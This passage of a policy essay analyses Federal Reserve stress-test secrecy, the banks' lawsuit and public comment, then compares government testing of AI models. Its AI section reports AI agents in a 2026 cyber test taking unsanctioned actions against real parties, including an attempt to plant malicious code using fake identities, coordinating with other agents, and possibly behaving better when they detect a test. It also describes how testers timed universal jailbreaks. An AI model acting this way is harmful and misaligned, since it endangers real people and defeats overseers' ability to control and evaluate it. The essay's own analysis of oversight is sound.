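Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, treat the question as a game between a regulator and a bank. The bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one, and it knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only its model's estimate of that value, which may be wrong. The bank always prefers the risky asset because it doesn't bear the full social cost of a crisis. The regulator prefers the risky asset only if it would keep enough of its value. The game has four steps:

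1. The regulator announces a passing mark and says whether it will reveal its model's estimate.
2. The bank learns the asset's true value in a crisis. The regulator gets its estimate and reveals it if it promised to.
3. The bank chooses an asset.
4. The safe asset always passes. The risky one passes if the estimate is above the mark. If the bank fails, it must switch to the safe asset and also pays a penalty.

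The payoffs below follow an example in the paper, with invented numbers. Each asset costs $100, and the safe one always pays back $100. The risky one pays $200 in normal times. In a crisis, which has a 20 percent chance of happening, a good risky asset pays $80 and a bad one pays $20. If the bank holds either risky asset in a crisis, society loses another $350, perhaps because the bank stops lending.

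The bank's expected gain over the safe asset is $76 from a good risky asset (0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 80 − 100) and $64 from a bad one. Society's expected gain is $70 lower in each case (20 percent of $350), so it gains $6 on average from a good risky asset and loses $6 from a bad one.

Half of the risky assets are good. A hard test passes 60 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones, while an easy test passes 90 percent of the good ones and 50 percent of the bad ones. Failing costs the bank $150.

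| Test | What the bank does | Society's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published and hard | Buys any risky asset that will pass | $1.50 |
| Published and easy | Buys any risky asset that will pass | $1.20 |
| Secret and hard | Never buys a risky asset | $0 |
| Secret and easy | Buys only good risky assets | $2.70 |

When the regulator reveals the estimate, the bank can game the test by buying bad assets that the model wrongly passes. When the test is secret and hard, even a good asset is a poor bet for the bank, because a 60% chance of gaining $76 and a 40% chance of losing $150 give an expected loss of $14.40. Society then loses good investments. When the test is secret and easy, only good assets are worth the risk of failing.

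Leitner and Williams prove that this holds more generally. If the regulator can set the passing mark freely, complete secrecy is always better than complete disclosure. But secrecy is better only if the secret test is easy enough, and the Fed's principles call for a conservative one. If the test has to be hard, publishing yields $1.50 in this example and secrecy yields nothing.

Publishing can also be better when banks differ a lot but face the same passing mark. Suppose failing costs one bank $50 and another $700. The second bank avoids every risky asset if the test is secret, whether it is hard or easy. The first bank produces a gain of $1.80 with a secret hard test and $1.20 with a secret easy one. If the regulator publishes the hard test, each bank produces a gain of $1.50, for a total of $3.00. This exception may well matter in practice, because the Fed applies the same models to banks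 as different as Goldman Sachs and Synchrony.

A regulator can also reveal part of what it knows, such as whether its estimate is above or below some cutoff. A bank told that the estimate is below the cutoff will usually avoid the risky asset. In the published version of their paper, Leitner and Williams (2023) find that some disclosure may be best when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very costly. The Fed also disclosed partial information from 2019 to 2025, but it described its models instead of hinting at a bank's result. Leitner and Williams warn that the hypothetical loan portfolios the Fed published could lead banks to hold more similar assets.

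There is some evidence that banks react to uncertainty in this way. Leitner and Williams cite a study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2016), which suggests that banks reduced mortgage lending when they were unsure how regulators would treat certain mortgages.

The game leaves out the Fed's main argument for publication, because it assumes that publishing the model doesn't change the accuracy of the regulator's estimate. Suppose comments improved the hard test until it passed 95 percent of good assets and only 3 percent of bad ones, a very large improvement to expect from a comment period. Publishing would then be worth $2.76, slightly more than the best secret test without those comments.

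The game also fits the old CCAR better than the current test. In the current test, the penalty grows with the projected loss, so banks probably fear a secret test less than the example suggests.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Barr also fears that the models will ossify. Risks can develop quickly, and if the Fed has to propose each important change, collect comments and answer them, it will change the models less often. He cites the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which he says became formulaic and missed the growing risks before 2008.

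Barr relies on *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), a paper by three Federal Reserve economists, Frame, Gerardi and Willen. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had written its stress test into a regulation, including the equations and coefficients, and used it to set the two companies' capital requirements. The paper looks at the part of the test covering 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and finds two faults, each of which led the regulator to underestimate losses significantly. The regulator never updated the equations or coefficients while the rule was in force, and its scenario assumed too small a fall in house prices. The test still showed both companies with enough capital a few months before the government took them over in September 2008.

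I would blame the failure more on fixing the model in a regulation than on publishing it. The scenario would have been just as mild if it had been kept secret. Publication may partly explain the outdated coefficients, because the regulator would have had to amend a regulation to change them. But a regulator can update a published model every year, and keeping a model secret doesn't stop it from becoming outdated. Either the mild scenario or the outdated coefficients alone would have caused a large underestimate, so gaming isn't needed to explain the failure.

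The case is also awkward for supporters of publication. The old coefficients were public for years, and outside scrutiny did not get them updated.

The Fed's 2025 proposal avoids part of this problem by letting staff re-estimate an existing model on newer data and update its coefficients without asking for comment, because this doesn't count as a "model change". The trade groups want the Fed to seek comment on re-estimation too. They suggest that in an emergency the Fed could issue a temporary rule first and take comments afterwards. That would help in a crisis like 2020, but it would help less with risks that build up slowly, as they did in the mortgage market, because no single year looks like an emergency.

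The trade groups also want the scenario guides to be binding unless the Fed explains a departure and takes comments on it. One of the proposed guides has inflation falling by 3 percentage points in the recession. A scenario with high inflation and rising interest rates, the kind the test lacked before SVB failed, would depart from that guide, so the Fed would have to explain the departure and take comments, including from the banks, before using it.

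### Do comments only push requirements down?

Barr also objects that banks will complain about the parts of a model that overstate their losses but not the parts that understate them. If the Fed corrects only what banks complain about, capital requirements will keep falling, which he calls a one-way ratchet.

Fixing the errors banks complain about can make a model understate losses, even if every complaint is justified. Suppose a model has ten errors. Five raise a bank's projected loss by 0.1 percentage points of its capital ratio each, and five lower it by the same amount, so the projected loss is right. The bank reports the first five and the Fed fixes them. The model now has half as many errors, but it understates the bank's loss by 0.5 percentage points. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is $5 billion of capital.

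The first round of comments gives Barr some support. Six trade groups called important parts of the draft 2026 scenario "overly severe" and "implausible", according to FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. The final version softened the shocks to commodities and mortgage bonds, as mentioned earlier. PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026) describes the mortgage bond change as technical, saying it brought the shocks closer to those for similar securities. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* web page has both the draft and final shocks, so outsiders can check which way each moved.

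The trade groups' long letter of February 2026 is about the models. Among their complaints:

- The Fed may count some losses twice. Suppose a bond falls from $100 to $70 in the market shock, and a separate model then charges the bank $60 for the issuer's default. The projected loss is $90, although a default would really cost $60.
- The ordinary capital rules let a bank use a guarantor's default probability in place of the borrower's, and the models for corporate and commercial property loans should do the same.
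- The securities model should revalue interest rate hedges fully, and the test should recognise hedges that work but don't qualify for special accounting treatment.
- The documentation is inconsistent in small ways, such as writing 50 percent sometimes as "0.50" and sometimes as "50".

Most of these changes would lower projected losses, but the finer loan categories the groups also want would raise them for banks whose loans are riskier than their category's average. The Board already rejected Morgan Stanley's version of the complaint about double counting in 2025.

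The letter also challenges the Fed on "overlays", adjustments that staff make by hand. The Fed's policy is not to apply them to a single bank's model results. In a court filing of April 2025, however, it said that it occasionally decides whether to apply overlays to a bank's data before running the models. Both statements can be true, but an overlay may change the bank's capital requirement whether it is applied to the data or the results. The trade groups want the Fed to tell a bank when it has adjusted the bank's data and how much difference that made. The request seems reasonable, and publishing the equations would not meet it.

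So far the comments have disputed choices more than they have identified clear mistakes. PwC does mention one error, in the documentation of the model that generates the scenario, which the Fed corrected in February 2026.

Not every change has favoured the banks. The trade groups preferred a single market shock each year, but the final rule has two, an idea the Fed had raised in a question in its 2025 proposal. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, shortly before the vote, Bowman credited two new provisions to public comments. The second shock may be one of them.

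The Fed can reject comments, and academics or groups such as Better Markets can point out where the models are too lenient. But banks have far more at stake than professors do, because a single coefficient may affect billions of dollars of a bank's capital. The Fed could correct for this by publishing a list of places where its models probably understate losses and asking for comments on those as well.

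### Barr's alternative

Barr would avoid the problem by no longer using the test to set capital requirements. In his view, this would remove the legal reason for publishing the models. The Fed could then keep them confidential, change them quickly and run several scenarios a year, while still publishing each bank's results. Most banks outside the GSIB group would get a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent, and those with large trading businesses would face a new requirement linked to their trading risks. In exceptional cases, the Board could set a higher requirement for a single bank.

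The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups suing the Fed, calls this poor policy and a retreat from the Fed's promises, according to Banking Dive. Barr himself accepts that requirements would fit individual banks less well. Deutsche Bank's DB USA, for example, has a buffer of 11.5 percent under the current formula. With a fixed buffer, it would need 9 percentage points less capital unless the Board intervened. If the Board did, it would have to justify that decision without a published formula.

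## Are the models rules that the public must be able to comment on?

On 24 December 2024, five trade groups sued the Fed over its stress test: the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Ohio Bankers League and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce. Their members include JPMorgan, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and many of the other banks that take the test.

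The groups support stress testing and a capital buffer based on the results, as they say at the start of the Bank Policy Institute's *Complaint* (2024). They objected that the Fed wrote the models and scenarios without asking for public comment and did not fully publish the models. They wanted this to change from the 2026 test onwards. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* notes that they did not try to stop the 2025 test.

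The plaintiffs' full list of requests, in the Bank Policy Institute's *Plaintiffs' Motion For Summary Judgment* (2025), was more aggressive. They asked the court to forbid the Fed from enforcing the stress capital buffer after October 2026 unless the models and scenarios had gone through public comment, and to cancel the 2020 rule that created the buffer. The second request was odd because these groups support a buffer based on the test, and canceling the rule would presumably have returned banks to a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent.

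The day before the groups sued, the Fed had promised to seek comment on its models and scenarios. They sued anyway because the deadline for challenging some of the Fed's 2019 decisions was February 2025, and they couldn't be sure the promised reforms would arrive in time.

### Rules and adjudications

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) distinguishes between rulemaking and adjudication by US agencies. David Zaring, a law professor, compares the two in American Banker's *Fed defends stress test authority even as it explores changes*. An agency acts like a legislature when it makes a rule, setting a standard for a whole group, and more like a court when it adjudicates, deciding about one party.

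Before an agency adopts a legislative rule, which has the force of law, it must publish a proposal, let the public comment and respond to the important comments. It doesn't have to do this for an adjudication, where the party concerned argues its own case. Most of the lawsuit depends on whether the stress test is a legislative rule or an adjudication.

The APA does not draw this distinction sharply. It defines a rule as a statement of "general or particular applicability" with future effect, so a requirement for a single bank could in principle be a rule. But it separately requires agencies to publish substantive rules only if they are of general applicability.

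### The trade groups' arguments

**The models bind banks as a law would.** A formula sets each bank's buffer using the model's result, and a bank that falls below its requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The groups also note that Congress told the Fed to run the tests and gave it power to set capital requirements. Courts usually treat a binding standard made under such a power as a legislative rule.

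Their closest precedent involving a model is *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988). A steel company asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to take waste from one of its plants off the list of hazardous waste. The EPA refused, relying on an internal model that predicted how much hazardous material the waste would release. The agency argued that the model was only one of many tools and was not binding. The federal appeals court in Washington found that the EPA treated the model as binding in most cases, and held that it should have asked for public comment.

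The Fed could hardly use the EPA's defence, because its formula uses the models' result directly and its stated policy is generally not to adjust that result for a single bank.

*Batterton v. Marshall* (1980) may fit even better. The Labor Department used a statistical method to calculate unemployment rates, which it then put into a formula for emergency job grants to local governments. The same appeals court held that the method was a legislative rule. The stress test dispute is also about how an agency calculates the main number in a published formula.

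Neither ruling binds a court in Ohio, where the groups sued, but *Tennessee Hospital Association v. Azar* (2018) does. In that case, the appeals court for the region held that the government needed notice and comment to change how it calculated certain Medicaid payments to hospitals. The court also counted it against the agency that it had recognised the need for a rulemaking. The trade groups say the Fed recognised the same need in December 2024, when it cited the "evolving legal landscape" to explain its promised reforms. That seems a weak admission, since an agency may change a practice to avoid a lawsuit it expects to win.

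They make the same argument about the scenarios, which the Fed rewrites every year. For example, the 2024 market shock assumed higher expected inflation, while the 2025 shock assumed fading inflation and left out private equity.

**The Fed must publish its rules.** The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish their general rules and any amendments to them. The Fed described its models, but the groups argue that nobody could work out from the descriptions how it projected operational losses, such as those from fraud or cyberattacks. This argument succeeds only if the models are general rules, so it largely depends on the first argument.

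Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law must give people fair notice of what it requires. The groups argue that banks can't have fair notice of a standard they haven't seen. This is probably their weakest claim, because the Fed tells each bank its buffer before the bank has to comply. A bank therefore knows how much capital it needs, but not why, or how much more it would need if it made a particular loan.

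**The Fed gave poor reasons in 2019 and 2020.** An agency must give a reasoned answer to important comments on a proposal. In 2019 the Fed refused to publish its full models because banks might use them to improve their results without reducing their risks. The groups reply that supervisors could deal with gaming, and that a model banks can game needs fixing. In 2020, when the Fed tied capital requirements to the test, commenters again asked it to disclose the models. It answered that its methodology "was not part of the proposal".

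The Fed's 2020 answer looks much harder to defend than its 2019 answer, which gave a reason for secrecy, though the groups think it a bad one. In 2020 the Fed made the models far more important and declined to discuss them. But if the groups had won only on this point, the court could have sent the decisions back for a better explanation without ordering the Fed to publish anything.

To show that comments are useful, the groups cite a separate 2023 proposal on large banks' capital requirements, in which regulators published their formulas. By a law firm's count, more than 97 percent of the 356 comments opposed the proposal or raised substantial concerns, and the Fed's chair told Congress to expect "broad and material changes". This shows that comments can change a rule, but not that they improve it. If Barr is right that comments mostly push requirements down, one would expect the same result.

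### The Fed's answer

The Fed filed its response on 29 April 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). American Banker reports that the Fed denied that it had a legal duty to disclose its models or open them to comment. The Fed argued that the Home Owners' Loan Act of 1933 and the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 let it set capital requirements for individual firms as part of supervision. On that reading, each bank's buffer would be a separate supervisory decision.

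The 1983 law lets regulators set minimum capital levels and use "such other methods" as they consider appropriate. BPI replied that, under the Fed's theory, the agency could impose any capital requirement without following the APA's procedures or facing review in court, as long as it did so one bank at a time.

Less than two weeks earlier, the Fed had proposed averaging test results and repeated its promise to disclose the models. Jeremy Kress, a law professor and former Fed lawyer, said this made the Fed look disorganised. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thought the Fed had a sound legal argument but could see why it might concede on the stress test. A loss before a hostile judge could have weakened the Fed's other powers for much longer.

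### One model, 32 numbers

The stress test doesn't fit neatly into either category because the Fed applies the same models to every bank but gives each bank its own result.

Suppose the Fed assumes that 10 percent of commercial property loans default, and raises the loss on each default from 30 to 35 percent of the balance. The projected loss rises by $250 million at a bank with $50 billion of these loans, and by $50 million at a bank with $10 billion. Both banks would want to know whether 35 percent is right, and the answer doesn't depend on anything about either bank. Similarly, tax rates are general law even though every taxpayer gets a separate bill.

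The Fed's principle that two banks with the same portfolio should get the same projected loss makes it hard for the Fed to claim that it judges each bank on its particular circumstances. *McLouth* also weakens the Fed's argument, because the court required public comment on the EPA's model even though the EPA's decision concerned a single plant.

An agency may also develop general policy through individual decisions, as the Supreme Court accepted in *SEC v. Chenery* in 1947. But the Fed finishes its models first and then applies them to all the banks at once, rather than developing them bank by bank. The scenario is even harder to describe as a decision about one bank, since every bank gets the same path for unemployment.

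The Fed's argument is stronger for the later steps. When Morgan Stanley appealed in 2025, the Board examined an unusual loan portfolio and changed its assumptions for that bank's test. That decision looks very much like an adjudication, and asking the public to comment on it would make little sense.

A court could have treated the models and scenarios as rules and each bank's final buffer as an adjudication. On that view, the trade groups had the better argument about the models. The Fed could still set a requirement for a single bank, but would have to base it on something more specific to that bank than a common equation.

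Winning could still have left the banks worse off in some ways. In Zaring's worst case for them, the Fed would have made the test part of ordinary supervision and treated each bank less uniformly and less transparently. That would have strengthened the Fed's legal position while leaving the banks with less information than before.

The groups' theory would also require more public comment than the reforms they eventually welcomed. If the models are rules, then presumably so is any new coefficient that changes a bank's buffer, even by a tenth of a point. But the Fed's final rules require comment only on important model changes.

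### The case ends without a ruling

The trade groups wanted a decision by 31 October 2025, so that the Fed could change the 2026 test. Instead, both sides asked the court in May to pause the case. In the Bank Policy Institute and Federal Reserve's *Joint Motion To Stay Proceedings* (2025), the Fed said it expected to do the following by 30 September:

- fully disclose its models;
- seek comment on the models and scenarios for the 2026 test;
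- propose yearly comment on scenarios, and comment on material model changes before it used them;
- propose objective standards for designing scenarios, including the market shock.

This was most of what the suit had asked for. The pause also kept both sides' legal options open (National Mortgage News, *Stress-test suit pause lets all sides fight another day*). The judge agreed within days and extended the pause on 31 July, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court grants extension of pause in stress test lawsuit* (2025).

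The Fed published its proposals on 24 October, about three weeks later than planned. The groups were pleased but did not drop the suit. SIFMA's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency* quotes their complaint that the Fed would still have "inordinate discretion". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, another plaintiff, has a page about the case that lists no ruling on the merits.

鲍 reports that BPI and the American Bankers Association welcomed the final rules in a joint statement after the Fed adopted them in September 2026. On 5 December, the Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported that these and other groups had decided to withdraw the suit (*美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大*, 2026). The groups cited the publication of the equations and coefficients, the chance to comment and the averaging of results.

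No court has decided whether the models are rules. SIFMA's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency* describes public comment on them as "required by federal law", but that is the trade groups' position, which the Fed disputed in court. The question matters less for now because the Fed's new rule requires yearly comment. A future Board would have to amend that rule to return to secret models, and the banks could sue again.

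### Taking capital out of the test

Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor who led its work on bank supervision until 2017, argued in 2024 for separating the stress test from capital requirements so that the test could stay flexible and confidential. Barr made the same argument in 2025.

No longer using stress test results to set banks' capital is legally attractive. The models would then impose no duty on anyone, which would remove the main argument for calling them legislative rules.

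But the separation would have to hold in practice. The EPA lost *McLouth* because it followed its model in most cases while insisting that it didn't have to. If Fed examiners routinely told banks to raise capital after bad results on the secret test, a court might treat the test as binding again. If they rarely did so, a bad result would have much less effect than it does now.

The other cost is that a fixed buffer can't reflect what each bank owns. The table compares current buffers with a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent, and with one of 3.9 percent, about the average in the Fed's April 2025 proposal. The last two columns show the change in percentage points:

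| Bank | Current buffer | Fixed at 2.5% | Fixed at 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 2.5% | 0 | +1.4 |
| Morgan Stanley | 4.3% | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| Capital One | 4.5% | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| DB USA | 11.5% | −9.0 | −7.6 |

With the lower figure, every bank now above the minimum would need less capital. The higher figure would keep the average about the same, but safer banks would need more capital and riskier ones less. Barr's extra requirement for trading risk would make up some of the difference at a bank like Morgan Stanley, but probably little of it at Capital One, which is mainly a lender.

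Risk weights would still distinguish between banks, but only roughly. Business loans and credit card balances generally both have a weight of 100 percent, although the 2026 test projected a loss rate nearly twice as high on cards. Card lenders also earn more interest, which absorbs part of the difference. Unlike a fixed buffer, the current test takes that into account for each bank.

If the Board raised a single bank's requirement under the exception in Barr's plan, that would be an adjudication in the ordinary sense, and much closer to the power the Fed claimed under the 1983 law.

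## What does this record offer to governments that test AI systems?

The British and American governments both test advanced AI models before companies release them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a research organisation within the government's technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both face a problem the Fed faced in 2009, but with far weaker powers. Companies have a commercial reason to play down their risks, and outsiders find those risks hard to check.

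### How the UK institute tests a model

AISI gets new models through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to Shepparton News. Developers normally add filters that block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute, as a trusted partner, can switch some of these filters off to see what the underlying model can do. AISI's staff run the tests on the institute's own systems and review the records of what the model did.

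This resembles a top-down bank test, but the Fed needs only data about a bank's loans and can rerun an old test on data it already holds. AISI needs the model itself, so it can't test an unpublished model without the developer's cooperation.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that the institute (AISI) tests models before and after release, and that developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The trends report itself draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI has also published parts of its testing software.

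One of the report's results comes close to a standard measurement. AISI's staff timed how long they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the figure depends on the testers' skill, and they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

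### The cyber test of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI gave AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It wanted to compare a new network with an existing one. It left internet access on, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations:

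| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said several cases had come close to causing it.

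Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21 percent of its 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 11 to 35 percent. But they weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The runs therefore provide less evidence than 43 independent runs would, much as data on millions of mortgages held through 2008 cover only one recession.

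AISI also made mistakes. In some runs it set up the instructions wrongly, so the agent treated the task as solvable only by going outside the rules. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so this error doesn't explain everything. The institute also had no system for watching the test as it ran, so it noticed the problem through general security monitoring.

Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), gives the same count of nine runs out of 43 and came out alongside a further report by AISI. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they had noticed they were in a test.

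When Citi and the Fed disagree about Citi's losses, one can at least split the gap into revenue, loan losses and timing. The two explanations for the newer AI models' good results have opposite implications. Either the training improved and the newer models are safer, or the models detected the test, in which case it has stopped working and a good result is not reassuring.

### How the US handles releases

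The commerce secretary created CAISI in June 2025 by reorganising the US AI Safety Institute, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI works with developers to evaluate their models before release, and leads a taskforce with experts from defence, energy and intelligence agencies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would submit new models for security testing, then removed the announcement from its website, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports.

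President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, changed the arrangements. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order asks participating developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners.

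A week later, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter asking the White House to let CAISI resume publishing its findings. In an August letter, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked why the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders and blocked its reports.

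Khanna's letter also quotes a joint finding by CAISI and AISI that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not prevent it "from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". The finding is useful, but it doesn't include a success rate for those attempts.

Meanwhile the government was intervening in individual releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the public. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. In July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing system without a law authorizing it.

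Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis for the liberal think tank, returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, a legal publication. He points out that outsiders don't know which models the government's testing framework covers, who has seen the framework, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect AISI directly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had already called the programme a de facto licensing regime in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

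The executive order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, and a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That may be formally right, but a developer that had just watched a competitor lose two products would have taken a risk by refusing a government request.

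The administration finished its framework at the start of August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official gave no immediate details of what the tests measure or how the government will report the results. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to see the documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement in September. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government withheld all 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages and included the seven-page framework.

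Outside auditors are the newest part of the system. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the president in September. On 3 December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. The standards for the companies' internal controls are due in January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. So the auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against. The accord carries no penalties for missing the dates (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

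### Side by side with the Fed

The comparison with banking from here on is an inference from the two records.

| | Federal Reserve | UK (AISI) | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand data | Yes, through FR Y-14 | No, access is voluntary | Not formally, though the government has used export controls |
| Own tests beside the company's | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly classified |
| Fixed consequence of a bad result | Yes, the stress capital buffer | None | None that the public can see |
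| Checks on the tester | Validators, Inspector General, GAO, appeals by banks | AISI's own disclosures, and a planned outside review | No published outside check |
| Openness | Results, scenarios, equations | Trends, selected results, some software | Very little since June 2026 |

If testers can't demand access, they may miss the most worrying models, because the developers of those models have the most reason to refuse. The Fed faces a similar problem when loan data is unusable, and it assigns those loans deliberately harsh loss rates. A government could treat any model it hasn't tested as if it had the most dangerous abilities found in comparable models, which would give the developer a reason to ask for a test.

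That would work only if a bad result had consequences. In Britain, so far, the developer decides what happens after a bad result. In September, after the disclosures about cyber tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with its next model, Mythos 5.1, reports the change. AISI's findings evidently had some influence, but Anthropic chose the scale, the rating and the release date.

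AISI had paused its own highest-risk cyber tests by then. It resumed most testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). When the Fed needed time to revise its models in 2026, it froze the buffers so that every bank still had to meet its existing requirement, but AISI had no requirement to keep in place during its pause.

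The US government can impose much harsher consequences, but a developer can't work out in advance what will trigger them. This resembles the Fed's old qualitative objections, which banks called unpredictable. But the Fed published its expectations and usually gave general reasons for its objections, which is more than an AI developer gets, at least in public.

The US arrangement might not survive a lawsuit like the one the banks brought. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully create a mandatory permit system without authority from Congress, and that it doesn't claim any in the order. Calling the framework voluntary wouldn't settle the matter, because in the *McLouth* case the court looked at how the agency used its model in practice. But US law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill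 may prefer not to sue.

### Who checks the testers?

AISI is a young organisation and has made a good start at being open about its mistakes. It disclosed them about a week after discovering them, whereas the public learned of the Fed's "fundamental weaknesses" of 2014 only the following year, from the Inspector General. AISI also said it would work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. Anthropic examined the same test separately.

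A tester that reports on itself also decides what to look for. In the Fed's case, GAO kept a public list of unresolved problems. Britain's National Audit Office could do the same for AISI, which is part of a government department.

In the US, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency would catch an error. It proposes adding third-party assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers for money. The government would still make the final decision, as it does in FedRAMP, its programme for checking the security of cloud services.

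This would probably improve the tests, but the centres work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose work they were checking. The Fed had a milder version of this problem in 2015, when its validators reported to the official in charge of the stress test.

The auditors due by 31 December have the opposite weakness, because the companies choose and presumably pay them. Ordinary financial audits work the same way and are still useful, but this arrangement makes the auditors more like the outside reviewers of a company-run stress test than like a supervisor.

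### AI risk has no common unit

The Fed can add up a bank's losses on mortgages, credit cards and derivatives and compare the total with the bank's capital. AI test results have no common unit like dollars, so a tester can't add 17 unsanctioned actions to a seven-hour jailbreak. If a model does better than its predecessor on one measure and worse on the other, the tester has to decide which matters more.

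AI developers also have nothing equivalent to bank capital, which can absorb losses of any kind. A bank with a weak stress test result can hold, say, another $2 billion of equity to cover possible losses. If an AI model can help someone attack a power grid, the developer's equity may pay for some of the damage but won't prevent it.

A fixed consequence would therefore have to restrict the model itself. Suppose a government banned general release of any model that its testers could jailbreak in under ten hours. A team that was slightly less skilled, or had a bad day, might take 11 hours instead of 9 and so allow the release. Such errors matter less under the Fed's formula, because a small error in the projected loss changes a bank's buffer only slightly.

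Consequences for AI can be gradual too. Anthropic already releases the same model in two forms, Fable 5.1 with stronger safeguards for the general public and Mythos 5.1 with looser ones for vetted users. A rule could tie the strength of the safeguards, or the number of people with access, to the test result. Someone would still have to choose the levels, just as the Fed had to choose its 2.5 percent floor.

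### Less history, but more experiments

The Fed has decades of data on loan losses, while the models AISI tested in July were new. But the Fed has detailed evidence of heavy losses from only one recession, so this difference is easy to exaggerate.

Unlike the Fed, AI testers can run the event they are worried about. AISI put agents in the same situation 122 times and saw what they did. The Fed can't repeat a recession as an experiment, so it has to infer how borrowers would behave from a few past recessions, which happened under policies that may not return.

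AI test results go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and had replaced it with Mythos 5.2 by mid-November. The Fed's 2025 proposal allowed four months between the draft and final scenarios, so public comment on that schedule would take longer than the time between those two releases. A government could still take comments on its general methods once a year and change individual test tasks whenever it liked. The Fed's proposal similarly lets staff re-estimate a model on new data without asking for comment.

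The outdated stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shows the danger of a more rigid approach. An AI test might be useless after just one year without updates.

### A loan can't notice the test

A bank knows when its stress test is coming, and some banks have bought hedges that paid off in the Fed's scenario. But the test doesn't change how the bank's borrowers behave, whereas testing an AI model might change how the model behaves.

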